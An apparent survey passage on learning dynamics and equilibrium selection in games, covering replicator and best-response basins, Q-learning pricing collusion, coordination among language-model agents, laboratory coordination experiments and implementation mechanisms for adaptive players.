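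Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in 2025 that a sink equilibrium with a local source never has an attracting span. They conjectured the converse, that every sink whose span fails to attract contains a local source, and this remains open. The abstract of their paper seems to contradict the conjecture, because it describes the absence of local sources as insufficient for an attracting span, but the closing section lists the question as open. The three-player game of Abbadi and colleagues rules out a stronger version in which the local source must be a pure profile. It does not refute the original conjecture, because it has a mixed local source at the point where players 1 and 2 mix equally and player 3 plays top. Abbadi and colleagues still described the original conjecture as open in August 2026.

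A proof would not by itself provide a quick test, because local sources can be mixed profiles in any subgame, and finding one can be very hard. Biggar and Papadimitriou also ask whether a step-by-step procedure could add the missing points to a sink that is not an attractor until it becomes one.

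## Simulations and field data on learning algorithms

Most theorems about attractors concern the replicator dynamic. Under other sensible rules, the same strict equilibria usually attract nearby paths, but a path that starts further away can end somewhere different. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compared the replicator dynamic with the best-response dynamic, in which a small fraction of the population is always switching to the current best reply.

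### The same start, different equilibria

In a game with two strategies, the population state is a single number, and both the best-response dynamic and the replicator dynamic raise the share of whichever strategy currently earns more. They differ in speed but have the same basins of attraction, so the game's outcome cannot distinguish them. With three strategies, the best-response dynamic raises the share of only the best strategy, while the replicator dynamic raises the share of every strategy that earns more than the average.

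In a three-strategy game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments, this changes the outcome for only a thin strip of starting points. Golman and Page constructed a family of games in which it changes nearly all of them. This is one member:

| Payoff to the row | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| B | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-A and all-B are strict equilibria. If a third of the population starts with each strategy, A earns about −3, B about −331 and C 0.

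Under the best-response dynamic, everyone who revises at first picks C, so the shares of A and B shrink by the same proportion. B's payoff is 2 minus 1,000 times A's share. Once A's share falls below 0.2%, B earns more than C, and the population moves to all-B. A never becomes the best reply, because B players are always at least as common as A players, and an A player loses 10 each time it meets a B player.

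Under the replicator dynamic, A spreads at once, because its payoff of −3 is far above the average of about −111. B nearly vanishes. A then earns more than C as long as there is at least one A player for every ten C players, so the whole population ends up playing A.

Golman and Page's proofs imply that, for at least 64% of starting points in this game, the rules lead to different equilibria. If the −10 becomes −100 and the other payoffs change to match, the figure is at least 96%, and more extreme payoffs bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

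They admit that such games are unlikely to arise in practice, so they also added two strategies to a stag hunt, a predator and a naive type that only the predator can exploit. When the payoffs are extreme enough, best response leads to all-hare and the replicator dynamic leads to all-stag from almost every starting point. Under best response, players first switch to predator, which reduces the shares of both stag hunters and naive players. By the time few naive players remain, hunting hare earns more than hunting stag. Under the replicator dynamic, stag hunters earn more than the average from the beginning and keep spreading.

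These results cover every mixed starting state and let time run forever, but they leave out random errors.

### Pricing programs

Simulations of learning programs include randomness but run for a finite time. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices. Each program kept 3,375 value estimates, one for each price it could choose after each possible pair of prices in the previous period. The programs chose almost at random at first, and the probability of a random choice then fell exponentially.

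Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment, ending each session when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. They measured profit on a scale where 0% is the equilibrium profit of a single round and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, average profit on this scale ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

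They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both had settled at 1.78, with a unit cost of 1 and a competitive price of about 1.47, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost money overall by doing so. Programs without memory cannot punish a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

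Except when exploring, these programs could use only pure strategies, so the simulations could not show whether learners that randomise deliberately would collude. In about half the sessions in the main setting, each program's final strategy was a best reply to the other's on the path they followed.

At a mid-range learning rate and exploration speed, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if each period were five minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. Collusion was specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

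### Strategy or unfinished search

Because exploration fell exponentially, each program in the main setting made only about 250,000 random choices on average, however long the session lasted. The programs may have stopped searching before they found the profitable price cuts. Stochastic stability takes the limits in the other order, letting time go to infinity before exploration goes to zero.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, took the limits in this order for programs without memory. Their games include price competition in which the cheaper firm wins the whole market. Without exploration, both firms can charge any common price forever. If each firm explores at random with a small fixed probability, only the one-round Nash equilibrium is stochastically stable. A series of single exploratory moves leads there from any other resting state, but leaving it requires two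 exploratory moves at once.

Getting there can take an extremely long time, and Xu and Zhao attribute the delay to exploration. Suppose two firms with no costs compete for one customer, both charge 1, and each earns 0.5 a round on average. If a payoff next round counts for 90% of a payoff now, charging 1 is worth 5. A firm that tries a price of 0.2 wins the customer and earns 0.2. Q-learning adds 4.5, which is 90% of the best current estimate, so the estimate for 0.2 moves towards 4.7. But if both firms settled at 0.2, each would earn 0.1 a round, worth only 1 in total.

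The firms' programs therefore overestimate the value of low prices. When undercutting brings the firms down to a low price, its estimated value falls as they use it, until both firms jump back to a higher price. Each episode corrects some estimates, but further exploration inflates them again. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time to reach equilibrium grew faster than exponentially as the firms put more weight on the future. When at least one firm stopped exploring unprofitable prices, the programs reached equilibrium in a manageable time.

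This is strong evidence that high prices among memoryless programs are a temporary failure to learn. It does not explain the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed, which require memory. According to *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026), Abada and Lambin have argued that falling exploration may produce even these apparent punishments.

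### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for exact results. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) studies memoryless learners who care only about the current round. If they explore all actions with equal probability, only mutual defection is stochastically stable, at any learning rate. If they explore by the logit rule, trying an action less often the further its estimated value is below the best one, cooperation can last.

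Suppose mutual defection in the earlier prisoner's dilemma gives each player 0.5 instead of 1. At the most durable cooperative state, the estimate for cooperating is 2 and the estimate for defecting is 0.5, so a player who tries defecting must overcome a gap of 1.5. To leave defection, both players must try cooperating in the same round, and each must overcome a gap of 0.5, for a total of 1. If one joint trial is enough to make cooperation look better, cooperation is harder to leave than defection and prevails in the long run.

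With a learning rate of 0.1, the players need three joint trials in a row, and the gaps add up to 1.84, so defection wins. With the original payoff of 1 for mutual defection, defection wins at every learning rate, because the gaps in the first joint trial alone add up to 2, while the gap for leaving cooperation is only 1.

Dolgopolov proved that, between exploratory moves, these learners always settle on a pure profile. Banchio and Mantegazza studied an averaged, continuous-time version of memoryless Q-learning, which describes the limit of very small steps. For some payoffs and exploration rates, they found an additional equilibrium that is not a pure profile. The estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal there, so players cooperate part of the time.

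Learners who remember the last round can also sustain cooperation by responding to defections. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a program playing against itself can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, which here means cooperating whenever both players did the same thing last time. The initial estimates must be optimistic enough, and the steps and exploration small enough. The program passes through three phases:

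1. It always defects. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards its true, low value, until the untested estimate for cooperating is higher.
2. It cooperates after mutual defection but still defects after mutual cooperation, so play alternates between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation now sinks as well.
3. It cooperates after mutual cooperation too, and keeps doing so.

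With high probability, the program starts cooperating within a number of rounds proportional to one over the learning rate. In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting, cooperation was common when exploration and learning steps were small and disappeared at an exploration rate of 20%. The proof depends on self-play, in which both players share one table of estimates and so switch strategies together. A separate learner who switched alone would meet a partner who still defects. The theorem shows that the program reaches cooperation in finite time, but not how often it cooperates in the long run.

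Meylahn and Schäfer studied players who learn separately and never stop exploring, and measured how much time they spend cooperating. They predicted that a strategy lasts longer if its two actions differ more in estimated value in the situation where that difference is smallest. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.8, mutual defection pays each 0.1, a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. With 10% exploration, the rule predicts that win-stay, lose-shift will outlast always defecting if players value a payoff in the next round at more than 54% of the same payoff now. With 20% exploration, the threshold rises to 71%.

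Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of settings, with 200 million rounds from each of ten starting points. It was usually right about whether cooperation or defection dominated, which weakens the claim that cooperation requires exploration to fade out. But the tests used learning and exploration rates of 10% to 20%. At lower rates, runs from different starting points often still disagreed after 200 million rounds, so even runs this long can be too short to show the long-run outcome. The main analysis tracked five pure strategies that players used most often. As a check, they counted how often each pair of actions occurred, which covers all strategies.

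*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies the tree method of stochastic stability to learners who test and revise their beliefs about opponents. It concludes that the design of exploration determines whether collusion persists. Unlike most of these analyses, the folk theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues covers learners with mixed strategies, but only from some starting points.

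### Petrol stations in Germany

Machine-learning software for setting petrol prices spread in Germany after 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu compared the margins of stations that adopted it with those of stations that did not. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary of the study, published in 2024, margins rose only when several competitors used such software. A 2020 working paper reported a 9% increase for stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had.

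The margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted. If each period lasts five minutes, a year has about 105,000 periods, roughly an eighth of the average session in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

The researchers could not observe who had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They used decisions at each brand's headquarters to account for stations choosing whether to adopt. Their data contain prices but not the programs' estimates, memory or exploration, so higher margins are consistent with both learned punishment and programs that had not yet discovered profitable price cuts. The researchers also cannot tell from margins whether a program randomised its prices or followed a fixed rule that responded to conditions they could not see.

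### Conventions among language models

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied coordination in groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a shared list. They received a reward if the names matched and a penalty if not. The agents remembered only their own recent interactions and did not know that they belonged to a group. The groups came to use a single name without central instruction.

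Coordinating on any of the names is a strict equilibrium with the same payoff, so theories that assume equally likely errors do not predict which one will emerge. Yet the groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents with no memories showed no preference. The bias therefore came from how the agents responded to their history. A large enough minority that always used another name could overturn an established convention.

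These groups reached a convention within a few dozen interactions per agent. That is far too short to show which convention would last under rare errors, since about half the agents in a group of 24 would have to err at nearly the same time to upset a convention. But the experiments tracked the shares of all names before a convention formed, so they covered mixed population states as well as the final one-strategy states.

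## Laboratory experiments with people

The language models settled on a name too quickly to show which convention would last, and the same is true of most groups of people in laboratories. The theorems assume unlimited time and error rates that approach zero, while volunteers play for an hour or two and often err in several per cent of their choices. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, accept that nobody can test stochastic stability empirically. An experiment can show which way play moves from its starting point, and which learning rule and kind of error fit people's choices. The theorems' predictions depend on both the learning rule and the kind of error.

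### Coordination and the cost of being wrong

The classic evidence on coordination comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In its minimum-effort game, each member of a group picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earns $1.30 if all pick 7 and 70 cents if all pick 1. All picking the same number is a strict equilibrium, whichever number it is, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10 cents.

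In one experiment, 107 people played ten rounds in seven groups of 14 to 16. In the first round, 33 people picked the number 7 and two picked 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest number picked in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 77 people were picking 1. When two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs ended at 7.

Error counting predicts the collapse in large groups. One person who picks 1 makes 1 the best reply for everyone else, but a group at 1 moves up only if all but one of its members make errors. In a pair, one error is enough in either direction, so error counting does not favour any number. Imitation also pushes large groups down. If everyone picks 7 and one person then drops to 6, that person earns $1.20 and the others $1.10, so anyone who copies the top earner drops too.

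Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, found that the pattern in these results matches predictions from evolutionary stability and that the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain it. But Lim and Neary point out that all the standard noisy dynamics push play towards the low equilibrium, so we cannot tell from the experiment which one people follow.

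Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck designed three stag hunts that most theories treat as the same game. The payoffs are in cents.

| Cost of a wrong choice | Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Low | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

In all three games, stag is the better choice only if more than 80% of the others hunt it. The games therefore have the same basins of attraction under the replicator dynamic and the same error counts. They differ in how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters loses 40 cents in the first game, 20 in the second and 12 in the third.

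People played in groups of eight, randomly paired, for 75 rounds. The more a wrong choice cost, the faster groups moved toward playing hare and the more often they ended up there. A theory based only on which action is better would not predict this effect.

The games differed in how safe hare was as well as in the cost of a wrong choice. Whatever the other player does, hare pays between 35 and 40 in the high-cost game and between 12 and 42 in the low-cost game. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports three stag hunts that separate the two effects. Many more people hunted hare when it became safer and the cost of a wrong choice stayed the same, but choices did not change when the cost rose and hare's relative safety stayed the same. So Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck's groups may have moved to hare largely because it was safe.

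Despite these two results, people do not always end at the risk-dominant convention. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, people played repeated coordination games with their neighbours in a network. Experienced players coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoff even though it was riskier. Inexperienced players reached a convention by adapting, and the shape of the network did not affect how often they reached the one with the higher payoff. How people responded to deviations from an established convention also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant one.

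### What people's errors look like

In the stag hunt, noise favours different conventions depending on whether people take more care when they earn a lot or when they would lose a lot by deviating. In two experiments that measured errors directly, people nearly always chose the best reply to what others had done in the previous round.

In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) found that 96% of decisions in coordination games on networks were best replies of this kind. Deviations were less frequent when they involved a larger loss, as the logit rule assumes. Deviation rates also varied from person to person and depended on recent payoffs in a way that resembled trial and error.

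Lim and Neary ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. Everyone chose between two actions, *a* and *b*, and earned more when more of the others chose the same one. Group A preferred to coordinate on *a* and group B on *b*. In the first of three games, group A's 11 members each earned 57 points if everyone chose *a* and 43 if everyone chose *b*, while group B's nine members each earned 33 and 67. The game also had a split equilibrium, in which each group chose its preferred action and members of A and B earned only 30 and 28 points respectively.

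Over 92% of choices were best replies. The remaining errors did not fit the uniform model or the logit rule:

- They became rarer as the session went on.
- They were persistent. In the first game, people who had just deviated did so again 53% of the time, compared with 3% for people who had not.
- They had a direction. In the first game, when *a* was the best reply, members of group B deviated 21% of the time and members of group A 2%.
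- They were less common when the best reply paid more, but what the deviation itself would have paid made no clear difference.

Some players said afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current convention. Error counting, however, assumes that people err independently. If deviators persist and share a goal, they can become numerous enough to end a convention far sooner than error counting implies.

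Lim and Neary's result seems to suggest that people experiment less when they are earning a lot, while Mäs and Nax's seems to suggest that people avoid costly mistakes. But Lim and Neary's game makes it hard to tell these two explanations apart. Each additional person who chooses *a* raises the payoff from *a* and lowers the payoff from *b*, so whenever the best reply pays well, deviating from it also means losing a lot. The experiments also gave players different information, since Mäs and Nax did not tell people the shape of the network or what others earned.

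The three games allow a rough check of the models' long-run predictions, because the models disagree about them.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of groups A and B | 11 and 9 | 12 and 8 | 15 and 5 |
| Prediction with uniform errors | all *b* | all *a* | all *a* |
| Prediction with logit errors | all *b* | all *a* | all *b* |
| Prediction if people deviate only towards their favourite | all *b* | all *b* | all *b* |
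| Where play mostly settled | all *b* | all *a* | all *a* |

A model with uniform errors predicts all three outcomes, although people's errors were clearly not uniform. The match is weak evidence for the model, because the outcomes may reflect how easy each convention was to reach within 200 rounds. Nearly all moves between all-*a* and all-*b* passed through the split equilibrium. In game 3, one error by a member of group B makes *a* the best reply for the rest of that group, which moves the population from the split to all-*a*. Moving from the split to all-*b* takes seven errors by group A.

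Play moved between basins of attraction at least 5 times in every session and 27 times in one. Transitions that take extremely long in the theory can therefore happen within an hour among 20 people when an intermediate equilibrium is fragile and errors are common.

*Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) tests the idea that errors arise because people have a limited capacity to process payoffs, which they adapt to the range of games they expect to face. As this predicts, people coordinated more often when the experimenters drew the payoffs from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this noise. If they are right, error rates in the same game can depend on which other games the players have seen, whereas the standard models treat the noise level as fixed.

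### Populations that stay mixed

In hawk-dove, the replicator dynamic leads a single population to the mixed equilibrium, but when there are two separate populations, it leads one to all hawks and the other to all doves. Lim and Neary report that Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman found both outcomes when people played in continuous time.

Rock-paper-scissors is a harder test, because the average over time can look like an equilibrium while play keeps moving. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, added a fourth strategy called Dumb, which is not the best reply to any pure strategy, although the mixed equilibrium uses it half the time. The equilibrium was stable under learning in one version of the game and unstable in the other. Each of the 12 sessions had 12 people, who played in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. Choices were noisy and showed no clear cycles,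 but when payoffs were high and the equilibrium was unstable, average play was slightly closer to the average of the cycle that learning theory predicts than to the equilibrium.

In their next experiment, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins made adjustment nearly continuous (*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, 2013). They ran 11 sessions, each with eight people and 25 three-minute periods. Every player was matched at every moment against the average of all the others, and could choose any mixed strategy by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed how much each choice would currently earn. In the slow condition, a player's strategy moved gradually towards the chosen point, taking ten seconds to cross the triangle.

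| Payoff to the row | Stable: other plays rock | Stable: paper | Stable: scissors | Unstable: other plays rock | Unstable: paper | Unstable: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 36 | 24 | 66 | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Paper | 96 | 36 | 30 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Scissors | 24 | 96 | 36 | 0 | 72 | 60 |

In both games, the only equilibrium is 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, with an average payoff of 48. In the unstable game, a loss lowers a player's payoff, compared with a tie, by five times as much as a win raises it. In the stable game, this ratio is reversed. Under the best-response dynamic, paths in the stable game spiral in to the equilibrium, while those in the unstable game approach a triangular loop around it. The average along that loop differs slightly from the equilibrium.

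| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Average of the predicted loop, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| People, stable game, slow | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| People, unstable game, slow | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| People, unstable game, instant | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |

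These averages are close to the equilibrium, though in the unstable game they are slightly closer to the loop's average. But the population was almost never at either point. In the unstable game with slow adjustment, it circled the equilibrium about eight times per period, always in the predicted direction. When the experimenters reversed which strategy beats which, the direction reversed too.

The theory was wrong about the stable game, where cycles were smaller and usually shrank from one period to the next but did not die out. Even in later periods, the population shares stayed a straight-line distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium shares.

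Cason and colleagues think the size of people's adjustments may explain this, since large enough jumps can keep play moving even around a stable equilibrium. The data support this explanation. In the stable game, the average squared distance from equilibrium was 0.014 with slow adjustment and 0.039 with instant adjustment. When people chose only once every nine seconds, it was 0.048 with mixed strategies and 0.093 with only pure strategies.

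Earlier experiments found no cycles, possibly because players chose simultaneously and could use only pure strategies. Cason and colleagues also saw no consistent direction of rotation in the stable game when people chose every nine seconds. A later comment corrected two mathematical mistakes in how they counted cycles and reported significant cycles in those treatments as well.

Learning rules also predict different behaviour in the unstable game. Under the replicator dynamic, cycles should grow until almost the whole population plays one strategy at a time. Under the exact best-response dynamic, they should reach the triangular loop, at an average squared distance of 0.187. Observed cycles stayed well inside that loop, which fits a best-response rule with a good deal of noise. The three researchers later studied competing sellers in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and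 Cycles*. Prices were close to the equilibrium distribution when it was stable under learning, but were skewed towards higher prices when it was unstable.

### Whom firms copy

Vega-Redondo's theorem predicts that firms that copy the most profitable rival end up competing away all their profits. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this with 120 people, who ran firms in markets of four for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output is 49.5 if the firms maximise their joint profit, 79.2 at the Cournot equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome, where profits are zero. There were six markets in each of five conditions, which differed only in what the firms knew.

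| What each firm knew | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Demand and costs, and rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing about the market or rivals | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that conditions were constant and the same for all | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit only | 138.9 |

The fourth figure leaves out one market in which a player kept choosing the maximum output. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because firms in both understood the market equally well. Seeing what each rival earned raised output by about a tenth, although players in both conditions could have worked out the best reply. Firms that knew about their rivals but not about demand came very close to the competitive outcome, as the theorem predicts. Output in the last row is far above that level, and those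 firms lost money in almost every round, perhaps because some players did not understand the situation.

A follow-up, *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000), compared firms that saw each rival's actions and profits with firms that saw only averages. Firms with the more detailed information again competed harder. These results run against the common view among competition authorities that detailed data about rivals make collusion easier.

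Vega-Redondo's result also depends on firms watching rivals in their own market instead of counterparts in other markets. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, varied only whom people could observe. This changed how competitive the markets were, broadly as the theory predicts. People were also more likely to copy someone when the gap in payoffs was larger, as proportional imitation assumes.

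In a repeated Cournot experiment by Bigoni and Fort, players not only imitated others but also favoured outputs that had earned them more in the past, as reinforcement learners do.

Given enough time, this second kind of learning may prevail. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck, Ryan Oprea and Simon Weidenholzer had people run firms in markets of two or three for 1,200 rounds. The players saw every firm's output and profit but not the payoff function. Within 50 rounds, the price had fallen close to cost, as in the shorter experiments. Over the many rounds that followed, firms cut their output and play became collusive.

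A simulation from the 40-round study suggests how this can happen without any agreement. Each simulated firm used only its own profit to decide what to do next. If its last change in output had raised profit, it made another small change in the same direction, and otherwise it reversed. Output averaged about 14.4 per firm, much closer to the joint-profit level of 12.4 than to the Cournot level of 19.8. When all the firms happen to cut output together, they all earn more, so they keep cutting. Near the joint-profit level, a firm that raises output alone earns more, which stops the decline.

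## Rules designed so that adaptive players reach a chosen outcome

Firms that learn to cut output together benefit themselves and hurt their customers. A planner who sets the rules of a game wants to choose the outcome that adaptive players reach, but usually knows less about their preferences than they do.

### The planner's problem

Implementation theory starts from a social choice rule, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each possible combination of preferences. The players know each other's preferences but the planner does not, so the planner designs a mechanism in which players send messages that together determine the outcome. The mechanism implements the rule in Nash equilibrium if, for each combination of preferences, its equilibria produce exactly the acceptable outcomes.

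For some rules, such as King Solomon's, no mechanism can guarantee that players reach the chosen outcome. Anna and Beth both claim a baby, and the king wants to give it to its mother. Each woman most wants the baby herself. The mother would rather see the other woman have it than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die. Suppose that when Anna is the mother, some pair of messages is an equilibrium that gives her the baby. That is Beth's worst outcome, so she must have no message that would change it. When Beth is the mother, she still can't change the outcome by switching messages, and Anna still most wants the baby. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and they give the baby to the impostor.

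Eric Maskin found the general condition, now called Maskin monotonicity: an acceptable outcome must stay acceptable if it has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any player's ranking. Solomon's rule is not monotonic. If the mother is Beth instead of Anna, "Anna gets the baby" is still first in Anna's ranking and rises from last to second in Beth's, yet it is no longer acceptable. When an outcome stops being acceptable under a monotonic rule, at least one player must now prefer some alternative to it that they did not prefer before. The planner can rely on this player, called the test agent, to expose a lie.

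### The canonical mechanism

Monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation and almost sufficient. The standard mechanism asks each player to announce an outcome, everyone's preferences and a whole number:

- If all players agree on the preferences and on an outcome that is acceptable for them, the planner chooses that outcome.
- If one player disagrees, the planner checks whether this is the test agent proposing the right alternative. If so, the planner chooses the alternative, and otherwise punishes the dissenter.
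- If several players disagree, whoever named the highest number gets their favourite outcome.

Critics call the number contest artificial and too complex for real people. *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information* (Cabrales, 1996) tests that complaint in a model with very unsophisticated players. Many individuals fill each role, and one at a time they may switch to any message that does at least as well as their own against the current population. They reach an acceptable outcome and stay there with probability one.

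If the players agree on a lie, the test agent gains by exposing it, and others then gain by joining the dispute and naming a high number. Telling the truth doesn't lower a player's payoff during the contest, so the players eventually drift into agreeing on the truth. Once they do, a lone dissenter is strictly worse off, so nobody changes their report. The proof requires slightly more than monotonicity, including a way to punish a dissenter without hurting anyone else. It doesn't show how long convergence takes.

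Cabrales also replaced the contest with an outcome that everyone dislikes. This mechanism has many bad equilibria, because when several players disagree, no single player can prevent the bad outcome. But those players lose nothing by switching to telling the truth, so adaptive players leave the bad equilibria.

### Mechanisms that rely on discarding dominated strategies

To implement rules that aren't monotonic, economists turned to stricter predictions than Nash equilibrium. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, and separately Tomas Sjöström, designed mechanisms that implement almost any rule if players discard weakly dominated strategies. Adaptive players do not reliably discard these strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

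Cabrales and Ponti studied an example of Sjöström's in which three players share one unit of a good. Players 1 and 2 want as much as possible. Player 3 wants either a third or a half, and the planner doesn't know which. Under the planner's rule, everyone should get a third if player 3 wants a half, but player 3 should get a half and the others a quarter each if player 3 wants a third, so player 3 has a reason to lie.

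All three players report player 3's preference. Players 1 and 2 each get nothing if their report differs from player 3's. Player 3's report affects player 3's payoff only when players 1 and 2 disagree, and telling the truth then earns 1/6 more than lying, so lying is weakly dominated for player 3. If player 3 never lies, players 1 and 2 do best to tell the truth too. But in other equilibria, players 1 and 2 both lie and player 3 tells the truth at most 3/7 of the time.

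The replicator dynamic can end at these equilibria. Suppose player 3 really wants a half, and each player starts with a 20% chance of telling the truth. Players 1 and 2 learn to lie because player 3 usually does. As players 1 and 2 come to agree with each other, player 3's gain from honesty disappears. Player 3 ends up telling the truth about 32% of the time, and the other two never do. Even if players 1 and 2 learn to tell the truth, player 3 may keep lying some of the time, and each lie leaves them with nothing.

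Best-reply dynamics reach the planner's outcome from every starting point at which all messages are in use. A best replier responds fully to any advantage, however small, so player 3 keeps moving towards telling the truth. Once player 3 tells the truth more than half the time, the others do best to follow. The bad endings are still a practical concern because Cabrales and Ponti cite experiments on related mechanisms in which reinforcement rules that approximate the replicator dynamic described people's behaviour better than a form of fictitious play.

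A small inflow of newcomers doesn't always eliminate untruthful states. If half the newcomers in roles 1 and 2 tell the truth but fewer than about 2.2% of those in role 3 do, one of the untruthful states is stable, even as the inflow shrinks to zero.

Most of these bad endings involve a mixed strategy for player 3, so an analysis of pure messages alone would miss them and find a different problem. If each player sends one message at a time and sometimes switches between equally good ones, player 3 can start lying when all three are telling the truth, without lowering its payoff. Players 1 and 2 then gain by lying too. The reverse can also happen, so play moves back and forth between truth and lies forever.

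Cabrales found the same weakness in Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism. When everyone is telling the truth, a player can misreport their preferences without lowering their payoff. Small fines then lead the others to match the false report, until the planner chooses an outcome based on preferences that nobody has.

A variant gives each player's report about themselves a small chance of deciding the outcome. A player who lies then always loses something, so truth-telling is stable. Making that chance smaller brings the planner closer to the intended rule, but it also reduces what a liar loses, and players who ignore tiny losses start to drift again. According to Sandholm, Ponti found a related problem in a well-known solution to Solomon's dilemma and proposed a mechanism that adaptive players handle better.

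### Which rules adaptive players can learn

In *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, Cabrales and Serrano (2011) asked which rules for choosing outcomes a mechanism can implement when players adapt. In their model, each player occasionally switches to a message that does at least as well as their current one against the others' current messages. A rule has absorbing implementation if play always settles on messages that no longer change and that give an acceptable outcome, and if every acceptable outcome can be reached this way.

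A fixed list of messages lasts forever only if it is a strict equilibrium, because an indifferent player eventually moves. This leads to two conditions:

- **Quasimonotonicity** is Maskin's condition with strict preferences. Suppose preferences change, but every alternative that a player found strictly worse than the chosen outcome remains strictly worse for that player. The messages that kept players at the outcome will still do so, and the outcome must therefore still be acceptable.
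- **No worst alternative** means that, for every acceptable outcome, each player can think of something strictly worse. Without it, the planner has no way to deter a dissenter. The condition is necessary if every player's message can sometimes affect the outcome.

With three or more players, these conditions are also enough to build a mechanism whose strict equilibria give exactly the acceptable outcomes. For absorbing implementation, the mechanism must also rule out endless cycles, such as players taking turns to win the number contest. Cabrales and Serrano don't need this requirement for a weaker goal, in which messages may keep changing but the outcome doesn't.

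Suppose three neighbours must choose between a park and a playground, and the rule excludes an option only if everyone strictly prefers the other. If Ana is indifferent and the other two prefer the playground, both options are acceptable. If Ana comes to prefer the playground too, the park is no longer acceptable. A Nash mechanism can handle this change by letting Ana switch the outcome to the playground whenever she likes. But if Ana is adaptive and indifferent, she will eventually switch, and the park will not last. The rule is Maskin monotonic but not quasimonotonic. There are also quasimonotonic rules that no mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium.

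Every state in this model is a list of pure messages. Cabrales and Serrano's results still hold if players reply to the mixture of messages in a limited sample of past play, as long as they sometimes use each of their best replies. But the proofs rely on indifferent players switching messages, so the theorems don't cover players who randomise in fixed proportions. Such players could stay at a mixed equilibrium of the number contest.

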